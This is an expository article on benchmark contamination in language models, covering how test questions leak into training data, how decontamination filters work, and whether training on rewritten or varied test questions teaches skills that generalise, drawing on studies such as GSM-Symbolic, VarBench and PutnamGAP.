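# Training language models on variations of existing questions: does it teach skills that generalise?

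## Test questions, training data and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models. Good items take effort to write, and once published they tend to appear in the training data of later models. One response to the shortage is to rewrite existing problems, including leaked ones, and train models on the rewrites. Each rewrite is called a variation, and the original is its seed problem. Supporters hope that a model trained on many variations will learn solution steps it can use on other problems. Critics object that the practice ruins the benchmark as a measure. Both claims depend on what text a model was trained on before the test and how similar that text was to the test questions.

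### Stages of training

A large language model is trained in stages, each starting from the model produced by the one before. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge collection of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 trillion tokens for the team's largest model, and most of the computing goes into this stage. A shorter stage called midtraining continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate written solutions, typically using examples that pair a question with a worked answer. Many current recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model tries a problem, a program checks the answer,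 and training shifts the model towards the attempts that passed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these stages for a model whose training data anyone can download. It adds preference tuning between fine-tuning and RLVR, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Test questions can enter training data at any stage. *K2-Horizon* lists three routes: web pages that quote benchmark questions, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that happen to include test sets. Ettinger and colleagues found much of their leakage in existing instruction collections such as Flan, whose makers had put benchmark questions into templates, sometimes using entire test or validation sets.

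This matters because a benchmark score is an estimate of how often a model would succeed on other questions of the same kind. That inference works only if the model has had no special preparation for the 250 questions in the test. Suppose a model would solve half of all new problems but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%, which is fifteen points above its success rate on new problems. In general, a model with a true success rate p that has memorised a share c of the items will score about c + (1 − c)p. A longer test reduces ordinary sampling error but not this error, which also can't be detected from the score alone. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer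 key.

### Degrees of contamination

Contamination is the presence in training data of a benchmark's test items, or of material equivalent to them. The trouble lies in "equivalent". Take an invented test item: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22. A training text that contains this item word for word, up to formatting, is an exact duplicate. But the training data might instead hold one of these four versions:

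| Version | Text in the training data | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Six trays of a dozen rolls come out of a baker's oven, and customers buy fifty. What number remains? | 22 |
| Translation | Ein Bäcker füllt 6 Bleche mit je 12 Brötchen und verkauft 50 Brötchen. Wie viele Brötchen bleiben übrig? | 22 |
| Changed numbers | A baker fills 9 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 80 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 55 |
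| Same structure in another setting | A warehouse receives c crates of k lamps and ships s lamps. Give a formula for the stock that remains. | ck − s |

Every row is solved the same way, by multiplying and then subtracting, but the rows differ in how much a model could carry over by memory alone. A model that has memorised the paraphrase already has the answer, 22, whereas memorising the answer 55 doesn't help unless the model also learned how to work it out.

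Researchers disagree about which rows count as contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that paraphrases and translations do, because a model can train on them and then score very highly on the originals. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also counts reworded items, but acknowledges an ongoing debate, because it is hard to tell whether a model that has seen a reworded question is recalling the answer or reasoning. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one test item, and excludes skill learned from other datasets for the same task. By that definition, the row with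 changed numbers does not appear to be contamination, since 55 gives no hint that the answer is 22.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition. It calls a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if the two are worded differently and learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. This covers the paraphrase, the translation and the warehouse formula, of which the baker's problem is a special case. It plausibly also covers the version with changed numbers, provided the model learns the method from that example and not just the number 55.

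The severity of contamination also depends on whether the answer leaked with the question. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks the exposure of complete items with their answers as the most severe kind and the easiest to detect. Derivative content does less damage and is harder to find.

### How word-sequence matching works

Decontamination means finding test items in training data and removing them. The usual method is to match n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A program standardises each test item, stores every overlapping run of n words in an index, and then searches the training data for those runs. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open pretraining dataset, puts the text into lower case, drops very common words, and stores runs of 13. It also filters out stock exam instructions and any run that occurs in the benchmark's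 own training questions.

The response to a match varies. In *K2-Horizon*, one shared run of eight tokens triggers a closer check. The program extends the match token by token, gives rare runs more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short items than for long ones. If the score reaches 0.85, the team removes the whole document.

If we count whole words, the baker's item has 18, which form 11 overlapping runs of eight. An exact duplicate contains all 11. The paraphrase and the translation contain none, and neither shares even two consecutive words with the original. *K2-Horizon* states that its filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. The version with changed numbers also contains none of the runs, although a human reader would see the resemblance at once. The three new numbers break up the text, and the longest unchanged piece ("rolls. How many rolls are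 left?") has only six words.

Runs of five would catch it, but they would also flag every unrelated problem that ends with "How many rolls are left?" The K2 team raised the length from the tool's default of five to eight to require a longer overlap. Even long runs can produce false matches. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both list the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on in the same order. Increasing the length reduces false matches but misses more copies, and no length catches a thorough paraphrase. This is why published filters let most semantic duplicates through, as Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed on real training data.

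Another approach compares texts by meaning, which takes more computation. One model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to the test item's. A second language model then judges each pair. Yang and colleagues proposed a filter of this kind, and Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar procedure to search for semantic duplicates.

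### What a higher score can mean

If a model's benchmark score goes up after it trains on new material, it may simply be recalling answers, such as 22 for the baker's question. Or it may have learned to solve one type of question, so that it can handle any problem about trays, rolls and sales, whatever the numbers, but does no better on the benchmark's questions about speeds or ages.

A wider gain can still be limited to the benchmark. People who write a benchmark's questions tend to favour a particular length, number of steps and set of tricks, and a model can get used to these habits. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for a gain that reaches items of the same benchmark whose duplicates were absent from training, but does not reach related benchmarks. Developers who train on variations would most like to see transfer, which is a gain on problems from outside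 the benchmark that are not variations of the seed problems.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination on a very similar scale. They measure how far a model's score exceeds what its performance elsewhere predicts, regardless of what it was trained on. In their example, a model scores 60% on a reference benchmark. Judging by how other models do on the two tests, it should score 37% on the original benchmark. It scores 72%, so they measure its contamination as 35 points. The reference can be a reworded copy of the benchmark, new items in the same style, or another benchmark for the same task. They regard failure on the reworded copy as the worst case and failure on the other benchmark as by far the mildest.

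One argument for defining contamination by its outcome is that leakage does not always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, had leaked completely into their midtraining data, but the model did better on it after they removed the leaked items, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

An experimenter can find out which kind of gain has occurred by holding back part of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark randomly in half, fine-tuned a model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both. Items whose duplicates or variations were used in training are called seen, and the benchmark's other items are called unseen. A control benchmark, which is a different benchmark of a related skill, shows whether the gain extends beyond the original benchmark. For MBPP,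 a set of short Python exercises, the control was HumanEval, another set of coding problems.

These three scores are not enough to distinguish recall of the seen items from skill at one type of question, because both mainly raise the score on the seen items. The invented scores below (per cent correct) therefore include results on fresh variations of the seen items, and the model has not trained on these variations. In this example, the two halves of the benchmark contain different types of question.

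| What the model has gained | Seen items | Fresh variations of seen items | Unseen items | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before training) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Recall of answers | 92 | 43 | 41 | 45 |
| Skill on one question type | 81 | 79 | 44 | 46 |
| Shallow generalisation | 78 | 77 | 72 | 46 |
| Transfer | 76 | 75 | 71 | 63 |

In real experiments, the rows for question-type skill and shallow generalisation can be hard to tell apart. The murder mysteries in MuSR, one of the benchmarks that Spiesberger and colleagues used, are all built from the same kind of logic tree, and the question is always which of two suspects is guilty. An unseen mystery is therefore close to being a variation of a seen one. Questions treated as unseen may also have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that this data contained exact duplicates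 of about half the test for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

The model scored 28% on True Detective, the control for MuSR, when guessing would give about 24%. The test may have been too hard to show an improvement, so an unchanged score on it is weak evidence that nothing transferred.

The comparison also needs a model trained for the same amount on similar examples that are not in the test. Palavalli and colleagues set aside such examples from the datasets that the test items came from. Training GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, on these examples often helped as much as training it on the test items themselves. Much of the apparent effect of a leak therefore probably came from training on the task in general.

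### Where a variation ends and a new problem begins

All of this assumes that we can tell variations of a test item from other problems. Yang and colleagues found a pair in GSM8K, which has its own training set, that is hard to classify. In the test item, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training item, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both items ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. The steps are identical (double, halve, subtract the years, add), and the answers are 43 + 7 = 50 for Emil and 46 + 1 = 47 for Diane. Yang and colleagues worried that a model would memorise the pattern and do poorly on problems that don't fit it, but they left open whether such a pair is contamination. Calling it contamination would be odd, because the training item was provided for people to train on.

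A judge model can still miss duplicates when it is given a written rule for identifying them. For programming exercises, Spiesberger and colleagues told their judge to count a training problem as a duplicate if it reworded the test problem or was a harder problem that contained it, but not if it covered only part of the test problem. The judge agreed at least 96% of the time on pairs that the researchers had labelled exact or equivalent, but it missed 30% of the competitive-programming pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

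Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds. Changing the characters' names in a well-known test of reasoning about false beliefs hardly makes it a new test, while a substantially different scenario might. They call the question of how much novelty is enough "murky", and point out that prior exposure also affects how people do on cognitive tests.

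A pupil who practises on thirty quadratic equations and then solves another in an exam hasn't cheated, because the course was meant to teach that skill. Resemblance to earlier questions is therefore not enough to establish contamination. Angulo and colleagues define contamination by what the score is meant to measure. On their definition, prior access contaminates a test when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability in question. They set no universal threshold. Instead, the tester decides before scoring on a set of changes that leave the tested ability the same, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause, and then reports the scores on original and altered questions with their margins of error. A gap too large for chance is evidence, though not proof, that the model depends on a familiar pattern. On this view, practice on baker problems is fair preparation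 if the score is meant to measure skill at two-step arithmetic, but contaminates the score if it is meant to measure the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

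## The argument for training on varied test questions

When a test question turns up in training data, developers usually delete it, and if too many questions have leaked they may stop using the benchmark. The argument for training on variations proposes another use for such questions. It has four premises:

1. Fresh, hard questions with checkable answers are scarce.
2. Varying a problem makes its memorised answer useless and rewards the model for learning the solution steps.
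3. Those steps carry over to other problems.
4. All of this holds even if the seed problem has leaked or is a test item.

The conclusion is that developers should vary contaminated problems and train on them instead of throwing them away.

For example, once a program has changed the numbers in the baker's question, a model earns no reward for recalling 22 and has to work out the answer. If it then also does better on problems about warehouses and bus passengers, the baker's question has helped to train a skill even though it was no longer useful as a test.

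No single publication seems to make the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to the first three premises. They describe human-annotated problem sets as scarce and argue that a model training on a small set keeps earning rewards for memorised solutions. They therefore have the model write variations of the problems it does poorly on. However, they start from training sets and make no claim about leaked test items. Their variations also rely on new wording and structure to discourage memorisation, since the original answer stays correct.

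*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to premise 4. It uses a language model to turn each benchmark problem into a small program that produces new versions and computes their answers. Its main purpose is to renew tests, but it notes that the same programs can generate training data. It recommends that developers who do this document it and keep some versions or whole families of problems out of training. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) creates variations to test models and mentions training on them only as future work. Earlier developers avoided training on questions close to those in the test. *WizardMath* (2023) reports that its team trained on questions a model had rewritten, but first searched for rewrites that resembled test questions and removed the most similar ones.

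### Three readings of the argument

Calling contamination a feature could mean several things. On the weak reading, a leaked problem can no longer serve as a test, so developers may train on variations of it as long as they report no score on its benchmark. This argument holds only if models can learn solution steps from variations of a leaked problem and apply them to other problems. The scarcity of fresh training problems is only a motive for reusing leaked ones. If fresh problems were plentiful, reuse would be harmless but pointless.

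Some training data already includes benchmark questions. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) drew part of its training data from a collection that includes questions from the benchmarks GPQA, OlympiadBench and TheoremQA, and filtered the data against the tests on which it reported results. It apparently used the questions unchanged, so it is a precedent for training on retired benchmark questions but not for varying them.

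The middle reading also covers live test items, meaning those that still measure something. It depends on all four premises, on a judgement that the skill gained is worth more than the measurement lost, and on live items teaching something that ordinary training problems don't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same performance as training directly on the test set. They present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, but the result also suggests that developers with a well-matched training set would gain little by training on the test.

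The strong reading, that the benchmark score still measures ability after training on variations of its questions, doesn't follow from the four premises. Suppose training raises a model's score from 50% to 70%, while its success rate on new questions of the same kind rises from 50% to 60%. The steps carried over and the model improved, but the score now overstates its ability by ten points. The strong reading therefore holds only if training improves performance on new questions about as much as on the benchmark's own. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that high scores from contamination were brittle, although the small models it studied had trained on the test problems themselves.

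### The supply of questions from people

Good mathematics problems accumulate slowly. Hao and colleagues counted 1,051 distinct problems from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam competition, a yearly contest for North American undergraduates. That is about twelve a year. The AIME, an American school competition that developers often use as a test, adds only 30 a year. Most of the older Putnam problems existed only in printed books, which the team had to scan and correct. By contrast, their programs produced 5,255 variations in a few hours.

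Commissioning questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's 448 graduate-level science questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a later collection of expert-level questions, set aside $500,000 to collect its questions. At the AI Engineer conference (2026), a speaker from Surge, which sells data to AI developers, argued that useful tests increasingly require people who can do more than the systems they are testing. Surge has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is supported by how difficult hard questions are to check. According to the online guide *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, the research group Epoch AI audited its own research-level benchmark, FrontierMath, in 2026 and corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

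These supplies might be enough if a good test lasted for many years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top models become harder to tell apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, they classed 42.9% as saturated.

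These figures depend on an unusual choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the analysis, the team calculated standard errors as though a test of n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. Treating these as 100 questions gives an index of about 0.8, which counts as high saturation, whereas using all 10,000 gives an index of almost zero. When the team used the full counts, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same saturation category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many are already saturated.

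Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the questions is not enough to keep a test useful. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

They list ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the latest version in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

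A test can also saturate because models have mastered the task, even if no questions leaked. Developers then need harder questions, and new versions of the old ones at the same difficulty won't help.

### Generators, models and open problems

The main reply to premise 1 is that programs can now produce questions in almost any quantity. *MatheMagic* (2025) presents a generator that makes a new arithmetic test whenever the user changes one starting number. *ReverseMath* (2026) takes a solved problem, supplies its answer, and asks for one of the original numbers instead. The baker's question would become: "A baker fills 6 trays with the same number of rolls, sells 50 and has 22 left. How many rolls were on each tray?" The answer, 12, is already given in the original question.

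Cheng and colleagues extended the generation of new question versions to competition mathematics. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote a question template, a program to generate valid numbers and a program to compute the answer. This cost about $100 for all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and about $11 for each AIME problem. Each new version then requires only one program run. Expert auditors checked 209 new versions of competition problems and accepted them all. The method works only where code can compute the answer, which rules out most proofs and conceptual questions.

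It also struggles to make the hardest problems harder. When GPT-5 altered the solution structure to increase the difficulty, average accuracy across 16 models fell from 84.9% to 68.7% on one AIME paper. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems chosen to defeat strong models, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. Cheng and colleagues fitted a line through four sources of problems:

accuracy on altered problems ≈ 30 + 0.47 × accuracy on the originals

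Problems that models solved more than about 57% of the time became harder, and the rest became easier. One likely reason is that a program must be able to compute every answer, which favours problems that can be solved by brute-force search over those that need an insight. A stronger model than GPT-5 might move this threshold towards harder problems. For now, automatic generation is least useful for hard problems, which are the most expensive for people to write.

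Generated questions also tend to resemble each other. *General365* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, reports that benchmarks expanded from templates often repeat the same reasoning structure. This limits how much a test gains from them. Suppose a test has n seed problems with m versions of each, and results on two versions of the same seed have a correlation of ρ. The standard formula for clustered samples gives the number of independent questions to which the test is equivalent:

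nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 30 seed questions each have ten versions, and the correlation between versions of the same seed is 0.8 (an invented figure), the 300 questions carry about as much information as 37 independent ones.

Language models can write questions without a fixed template. For *BenchBench* (2026), six models, plus some others for one dataset, wrote 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed filtering. A question can pass a filter and still have a wrong answer, and *SFBench* (2026) warns that a model writing questions from memory passes on its own errors and gaps. This may matter less for training. In *DéjàQ* (2026), a model continually develops new problems while it trains and retains those it can learn most from. Malformed or unsolvable problems score badly on that measure, so the system drops them.

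There is direct evidence that machine-written questions can teach skills that carry over to human-written tests. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning on entirely synthetic physics problems raised a small model's score by 5.7 points on TPBench, a private benchmark written by people. The model also gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public material. The team treated TPBench as its cleanest measure because the model could have seen the public material before the test, either directly or through training problems written by a larger model that had seen it.

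Unsolved research problems are another possible source, and their solutions can't have leaked. A proof checker can verify a formal proof that nobody knew in advance. But these problems are hard to train on. The reinforcement learning method that Liang and colleagues use compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them fail. *Prefix Sliding* likewise removed problems that strong models never solved. As tests, open problems can reveal exceptional ability, but each one works only until someone publishes the solution.

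### Scarce for training or for testing?

A training set for reinforcement learning often contains thousands of problems. Liang and colleagues, for example, used sets of about 12,000 and 17,000. The model should solve each problem some of the time. The problems needn't be secret, and a few can be bad. A test can be much smaller, and *SFBench* notes that most human-written test sets contain only enough items to detect differences between systems reliably. But the items must be correct, new to the models and hard enough to separate the best of them.

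The shortage is therefore mainly of test questions. Generators can supply as many school-level mathematics problems as training needs, and training on synthetic problems has worked in at least one area of physics. Training problems probably become scarce near the limit of what models can solve, where generators work less well and human experts are expensive.

This does not undermine the weak reading, since reusing leaked problems sacrifices nothing and the harder ones may be worth having. The middle reading looks less convincing, because it would use up scarce test questions to relieve a milder shortage of training problems. Adding GPQA's 448 questions to a set of 17,000 would enlarge it by less than 3%, and would use up a test that cost over $120,000. The trade would be better if the questions were far harder than any other training material and each could seed many useful variations.

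Developers also can't rely on a reworded copy to replace a used test. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on five benchmarks and then tried 20 automatic ways of updating the questions. No single method protected the results from contamination significantly better than unchanged questions did across all five benchmarks.

Some researchers would go further and make it impossible to train on test questions that are still in use. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing the internal states that a model computes after reading a question, instead of the question's text. Other models could answer from a translated version of those states but couldn't train on them, because training requires the original words. If this worked, it would protect a test from leaks, but not from becoming too easy. Once the best models all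 score about the same on a benchmark, it does little to distinguish them, so the case for training on its questions is much stronger.

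## What a variation changes and what it keeps

Developers who make variations of old benchmark questions can change the wording, the numbers, the setting or even the method needed to solve them.

### The age problem, rewritten

The GSM8K age problem that Yang and colleagues quote, shortened here, can illustrate each kind of change. Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to find the sum of the father's and brother's current ages, which are 43 and 7, so the answer is 50.

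| Change | New version | Answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Emil, now 19, will at 24 have lived half as long as his father and twice as long as his brother. Find the combined age of father and brother today. | 50 | Names, numbers, method, answer |
| Renaming | Priya is 19. When she turns 24, she will be half her mother's age and twice her sister's. What do her mother's and sister's ages add up to now? | 50 | Numbers, method, answer |
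| Shuffled sentences | What do the ages of Emil's father and brother add up to now, if he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24? Emil is 19. | 50 | All the facts, method, answer |
| Shuffled and substituted options | The seed as a multiple-choice question, with the options 43, 50, 55, 60 changed to 62, 47, 50, 52 | 50 (B becomes C) | The question and the correct value, but not its letter |
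| Irrelevant fact | Emil is 19, three years older than his cousin. When he turns 24... | 50 | Everything the solution needs |
| New numbers | Emil is 21. When he turns 28... | 56 | Setting and method |
| New setting | Three savings accounts receive equal deposits. The first holds £190. When it reaches £240, it will hold a third as much as the second and four times as much as the third. How much do the second and third hold together now? | £680 | Method |
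| Plan-breaking rewrite | Emil is 19. When his father's and brother's ages add up to 70, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. What do their ages add up to now? | 52 | Most of the wording |

All the versions that keep the answer 50 are surface variations. The version with new numbers and the version with a new setting are plan-preserving variations, because the solver still scales a known future amount, subtracts the growth and adds the present amounts. With the new numbers, the father and brother will be 56 and 14 in seven years, so they are now 49 and 7. In the savings version, the other two accounts will hold £720 and £60 after each receives another £50, so they now hold £670 and £10.

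The plan-breaking version looks like the seed, but Emil's future age is now unknown. Calling it x gives 2x + x/2 = 70, so x is 28. Emil reaches that age in nine years, so the two ages now add up to 70 − 18 = 52. A solver who follows the old steps and treats 70 as Emil's future age gets a total of 73 and a current age of −16 for the brother.

Real variations often combine several changes. For example, the Diane problem in GSM8K's training set changes the names, numbers and sentence order. Whether a variation preserves or breaks the plan also depends on which solution counts as the plan. Someone who solves every age problem by writing equations could use the same method on both the seed and the last version in the table. Researchers therefore compare variations with a reference solution, which a model may not have used.

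### Templates and their conditions

The simplest way to make variations with new numbers is to write a template. Suppose Emil is a years old now, and at age b he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. His father is now a + b and his brother is a − b/2, so the answer, the sum of their current ages, is 2a + b/2.

The template also needs limits on a and b, because some values make the question nonsensical. If a is 10 and b is 24, the program returns 32, but the brother is −2 years old. To avoid this, b must be even and a must be greater than b/2. b must also be reasonably large, since the father is always b years older than Emil.

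*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 templates of this kind, written from GSM8K test questions, with 50 versions generated from each. Each template specifies the variables, their possible values and conditions such as divisibility. A program checked that the original numbers met the conditions and gave the original answer. People read ten random versions per template and looked again at any question that fewer than two of the tested models got right.

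A language model can write the first draft of a template. In *VarBench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a model picked out the variables in each GSM8K test question, rewrote the question with blanks, and wrote a short program to compute the answer. Experts ran the program on the original numbers to check that it gave the original answer. The model also proposed a range of values for each variable. People had to change about 60% of the ranges, but only 15% of the programs. For example, one question concerns a robe that takes some bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. The model had allowed any whole number of blue bolts, so half the versions would have needed a fraction of a white bolt.

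### Rewriting from a solution plan

Templates change the numbers but usually keep the setting. Hao and colleagues wanted to change both, so they started from the official solutions. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, contains 1,051 Putnam problems, each with four renamed versions and one rewrite that keeps the plan of the solution.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 generates new names for the variables, and a program substitutes them throughout. One version uses descriptive names, another unrelated words, a third misleading terms and the fourth random letters. In a 1938 problem about the best shape for a buoy, the volume V becomes "volume", "calendar", "surfacearea" or "mnbvcxza".

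o3 produces the plan-preserving rewrites in five stages. The team illustrates the stages with the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab), which holds because (√a − √b)² can't be negative.

1. It breaks the official solution into separate claims and draws a graph of which claims follow from which.
2. It replaces each claim with a general description of the step, such as "square always ≥ 0" or "move terms".
3. It chooses a new mathematical object to start from. Here, b + c takes the place of b.
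4. It carries the replacement through every later step in the same order, which gives a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac).
5. It writes a question to which the new solution is the answer.

Five copies of o3 then judge the result. Each is given the original problem and solution, the list of steps, and the rewritten problem and solution. The pipeline accepts a rewrite only if all five judges approve it in two consecutive rounds. If any judge objects, o3 applies a suggested repair and the count of approved rounds starts again, for up to 15 rounds in total. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 64 (6.1%) needed repair, and all of them eventually passed.

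Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite has less than a one in ten billion chance of being accepted. This is hard to believe, because the calculation assumes that each judge errs independently 4% of the time. The judges are copies of one model reading the same text, so they could easily miss the same flaw. The 4% also comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, one of which had been rejected wrongly. It measures wrong rejections, but the calculation requires the rate at which judges accept flawed rewrites. Better evidence comes from a human check of about 105 accepted rewrites, a tenth of the total, which found no substantive errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

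### Wrong answers, ambiguity and changed difficulty

Some errors come from the seed question. Qian and colleagues found seven GSM8K test questions whose published answers were wrong, and any variation that reproduced those answers would repeat the mistake. Substituting a new element can introduce other errors. For a multiple-choice question about which technology is the newest, their model listed the electric car as a possible correct answer and radio as a possible wrong one, although inventors were building electric cars before radio existed.

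Rewording can also make a clear question ambiguous. Suppose a paraphrase of the age problem describes Emil at 24 as "two times older than" his brother. Some readers will take this to mean twice as old, and the answer is still 50. Others will take it to mean three times as old, which makes the brother 8 at that point and 3 now, so the answer is 46. A model that answers 46 has misread the author's intention but made no mathematical mistake.

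Changes in difficulty are harder to notice, because the answer key is still correct. In one GSM8K question, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys four lollipops at 25 cents each, and saves the rest for five days. The answer is $20. In a version by Qian and colleagues, she gets $68 a day, buys five lollipops at $0.52 each, and saves the rest for 76 days, so the answer is $4,970.40. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is much harder.

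This may explain why two studies from 2024 disagree about GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.1% when they changed the numbers in GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who kept their numbers close to the original ranges, found a negligible drop. The teams also used different prompts and selected different questions, so the size of the numbers may not be the only cause.

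Plan-preserving rewrites can have the same problem. In the original buoy question, the best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. The rewritten buoy has one cone instead of two, and the same five steps lead to a cubic equation with no such neat solution.

### What changed questions reveal about models

*GSM-Symbolic* became the best-known evidence that language models rely on familiar patterns, although its models are now old. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that changing the names in a question lowered scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the variations, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

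They also found that a model's score varied a lot between sets of questions made from the same templates. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart. They took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but occasional random mistakes could also produce it. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

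Adding irrelevant facts to the questions had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Such additions cut the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-mini by over 65% and caused significant drops in stronger models such as o1-preview.

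Hao and colleagues compared renaming with deeper changes on the same problems. Across 18 models, they report a median drop of 2.1 percentage points for the strongest kind of renaming and 10.3 points for plan-preserving rewrites. The medians calculated from the individual results they list are slightly higher, at about 3 and 12 points, but the drop is still much larger for the rewrites.

They also looked only at problems that a model had solved in their original form. The median model failed 40% of these after renaming and 70% after a rewrite. Overall accuracy fell by only two or three points after renaming, so the models must also have solved many renamed problems that they had failed in the original. Each model had one attempt at each version, so luck probably explains much of the change in both directions, and the difference between 40% and 70% is more informative than either figure alone.

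Most of the drop in accuracy on the rewrites probably reflects harder problems. Hao and colleagues asked another model to compare each rewrite with its original, without telling it which was which or how the tested models had done. It judged 487 rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about equally hard. On those 537, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, while no kind of renaming lowered it by more than 2.0 points. Accuracy on these problems started lower and so had less room to fall, but the relative loss was also smaller, at about a sixth of the starting accuracy compared with about a third for all rewrites. A smaller effect remains, since 17 of the 18 models still did worse on the equally hard rewrites than on the originals.

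In one of its failures, o3 didn't carry over the plan that had solved the original problem. The original asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ between two points, and o3 correctly found it by integration. The rewrite asks for the length of part of y⁴ = 16x⁶. Here o3 found the right endpoints but then calculated the straight-line distance between them.

The team also tested hints on four of the models. When a model had failed a variation of a problem it could solve, they showed it an expert solution up to the first equation and let it try again. For renamed problems, this raised the success rate from about 23–27% to 35–44%, depending on the kind of renaming. For plan-preserving rewrites, the rate rose from 16% to 23%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

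Hao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure have different causes. That may be right, but the test on rewrites had far fewer cases, so the data don't rule out that an expert opening helps similarly with both. It turned 15 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures on the rewrites, compared with 90 and 28 on all the renamed problems together.

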